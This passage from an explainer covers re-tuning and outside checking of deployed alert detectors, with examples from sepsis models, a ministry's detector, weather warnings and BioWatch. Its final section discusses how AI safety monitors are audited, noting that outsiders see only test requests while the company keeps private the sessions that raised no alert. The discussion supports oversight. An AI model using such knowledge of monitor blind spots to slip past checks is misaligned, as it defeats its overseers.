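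When a chart shows a change in the alert rate, someone still has to find the cause. The rate may rise because more people are ill, in which case the detector is working, or fall because a data feed has broken. It may also stay level while the model misses more real cases and flags more harmless ones, so the operator still needs reviewed samples and planted events.

### Re-tuning without chasing errors

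An operator who confirms drift can move the threshold, recalibrate the probabilities or retrain the model. Moving the threshold is enough if the model still ranks cases well. Retraining can repair the ranking, but it brings back the problem of hidden outcomes. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of test results have a 40% risk of serious illness, and alerts lead to treatment that halves it. The hospital's records then show 20%. A model retrained on those records will score these patients at 20%, and if the threshold is 30%, it will stop alerting for them. Without early treatment, their risk will return to 40%. Training only on a hold-out set avoids this.

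Retraining also changes what a score means. Epic recommends adapting its second sepsis model on at least 35,000 local encounters. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had adapted it, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still differed greatly between them. An operator should therefore choose the threshold again after every retraining and test it on later data.

The worst way to re-tune a threshold, and the most tempting, is to lower it after each miss and raise it after each false alarm. If both steps are the same size, the threshold drifts until misses and false alarms are equally frequent, whatever each one costs. The ministry's strict setting produces five false alarms and fewer than two misses a year, so the threshold would keep rising, even though a miss costs the ministry 24 times as much as a false alarm.

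Reacting to single errors also means reacting to chance. With an average of 1.6 misses a year, the ministry will have no misses in about one year in five and four or more in about one year in 14, even if the detector doesn't change. The ministry can instead decide in advance how many misses would justify an early review. Five or more in a year would be enough, because that would happen only about once in 50 years if the detector still worked as described. Fewer misses can wait until the ministry reviews the threshold in September. A single miss still deserves an investigation, since it may be due to a broken data feed or an ignored alert.

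### Checks by outsiders

Operators have reasons to judge their own systems kindly, and how much outsiders can check varies greatly between fields.

| Field | Who checks | What they can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | The forecasting agency, in public | Every forecast and what followed | The agency chooses the measures |
| Hospitals | The hospital itself; sometimes researchers | Scores, alerts and patient records | Many hospitals never look |
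| Public security and health | Government auditors | Records they can demand | Audits are rare and come late |
| AI safeguards | Outside testers the company admits | Responses to test requests | Live traffic stays private |

Weather services are the most open about how well their warnings perform. The National Hurricane Center issues a yearly verification report that covers its watches and warnings as well as its forecasts of storm formation, and publishes a database of its track and intensity errors going back to 1970. The National Weather Service publishes the share of tornadoes it warned of and its false alarm ratio. Openness is easier here because anyone can see whether a hurricane arrived, and evacuating a town doesn't change whether it does. An agency can still choose a flattering measure, such as the pre-2007 rule for counting tornado warnings.

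Hospitals have the data to run nearly every check described here, but few rules require them to. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on models in use, found many proposals for oversight but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, advise policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. A vendor can compare data from hundreds of hospitals, which no single hospital can do, but its interest in selling the product could bias its monitoring.

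Government auditors can demand records that an operator would rather keep private, as they did with ShotSpotter and BioWatch. But their audits usually come late. For example, GAO's report on BioWatch's ability to detect an attack was published 12 years after the programme began.

Outsiders mostly test AI safeguards by sending requests and counting how many get through. Only the company holds the sessions that triggered no alert. An auditor could sample those sessions and have its own reviewers read them under confidentiality rules, without the company publishing any user's data. The company would then no longer choose which sessions count as evidence that its threshold works.
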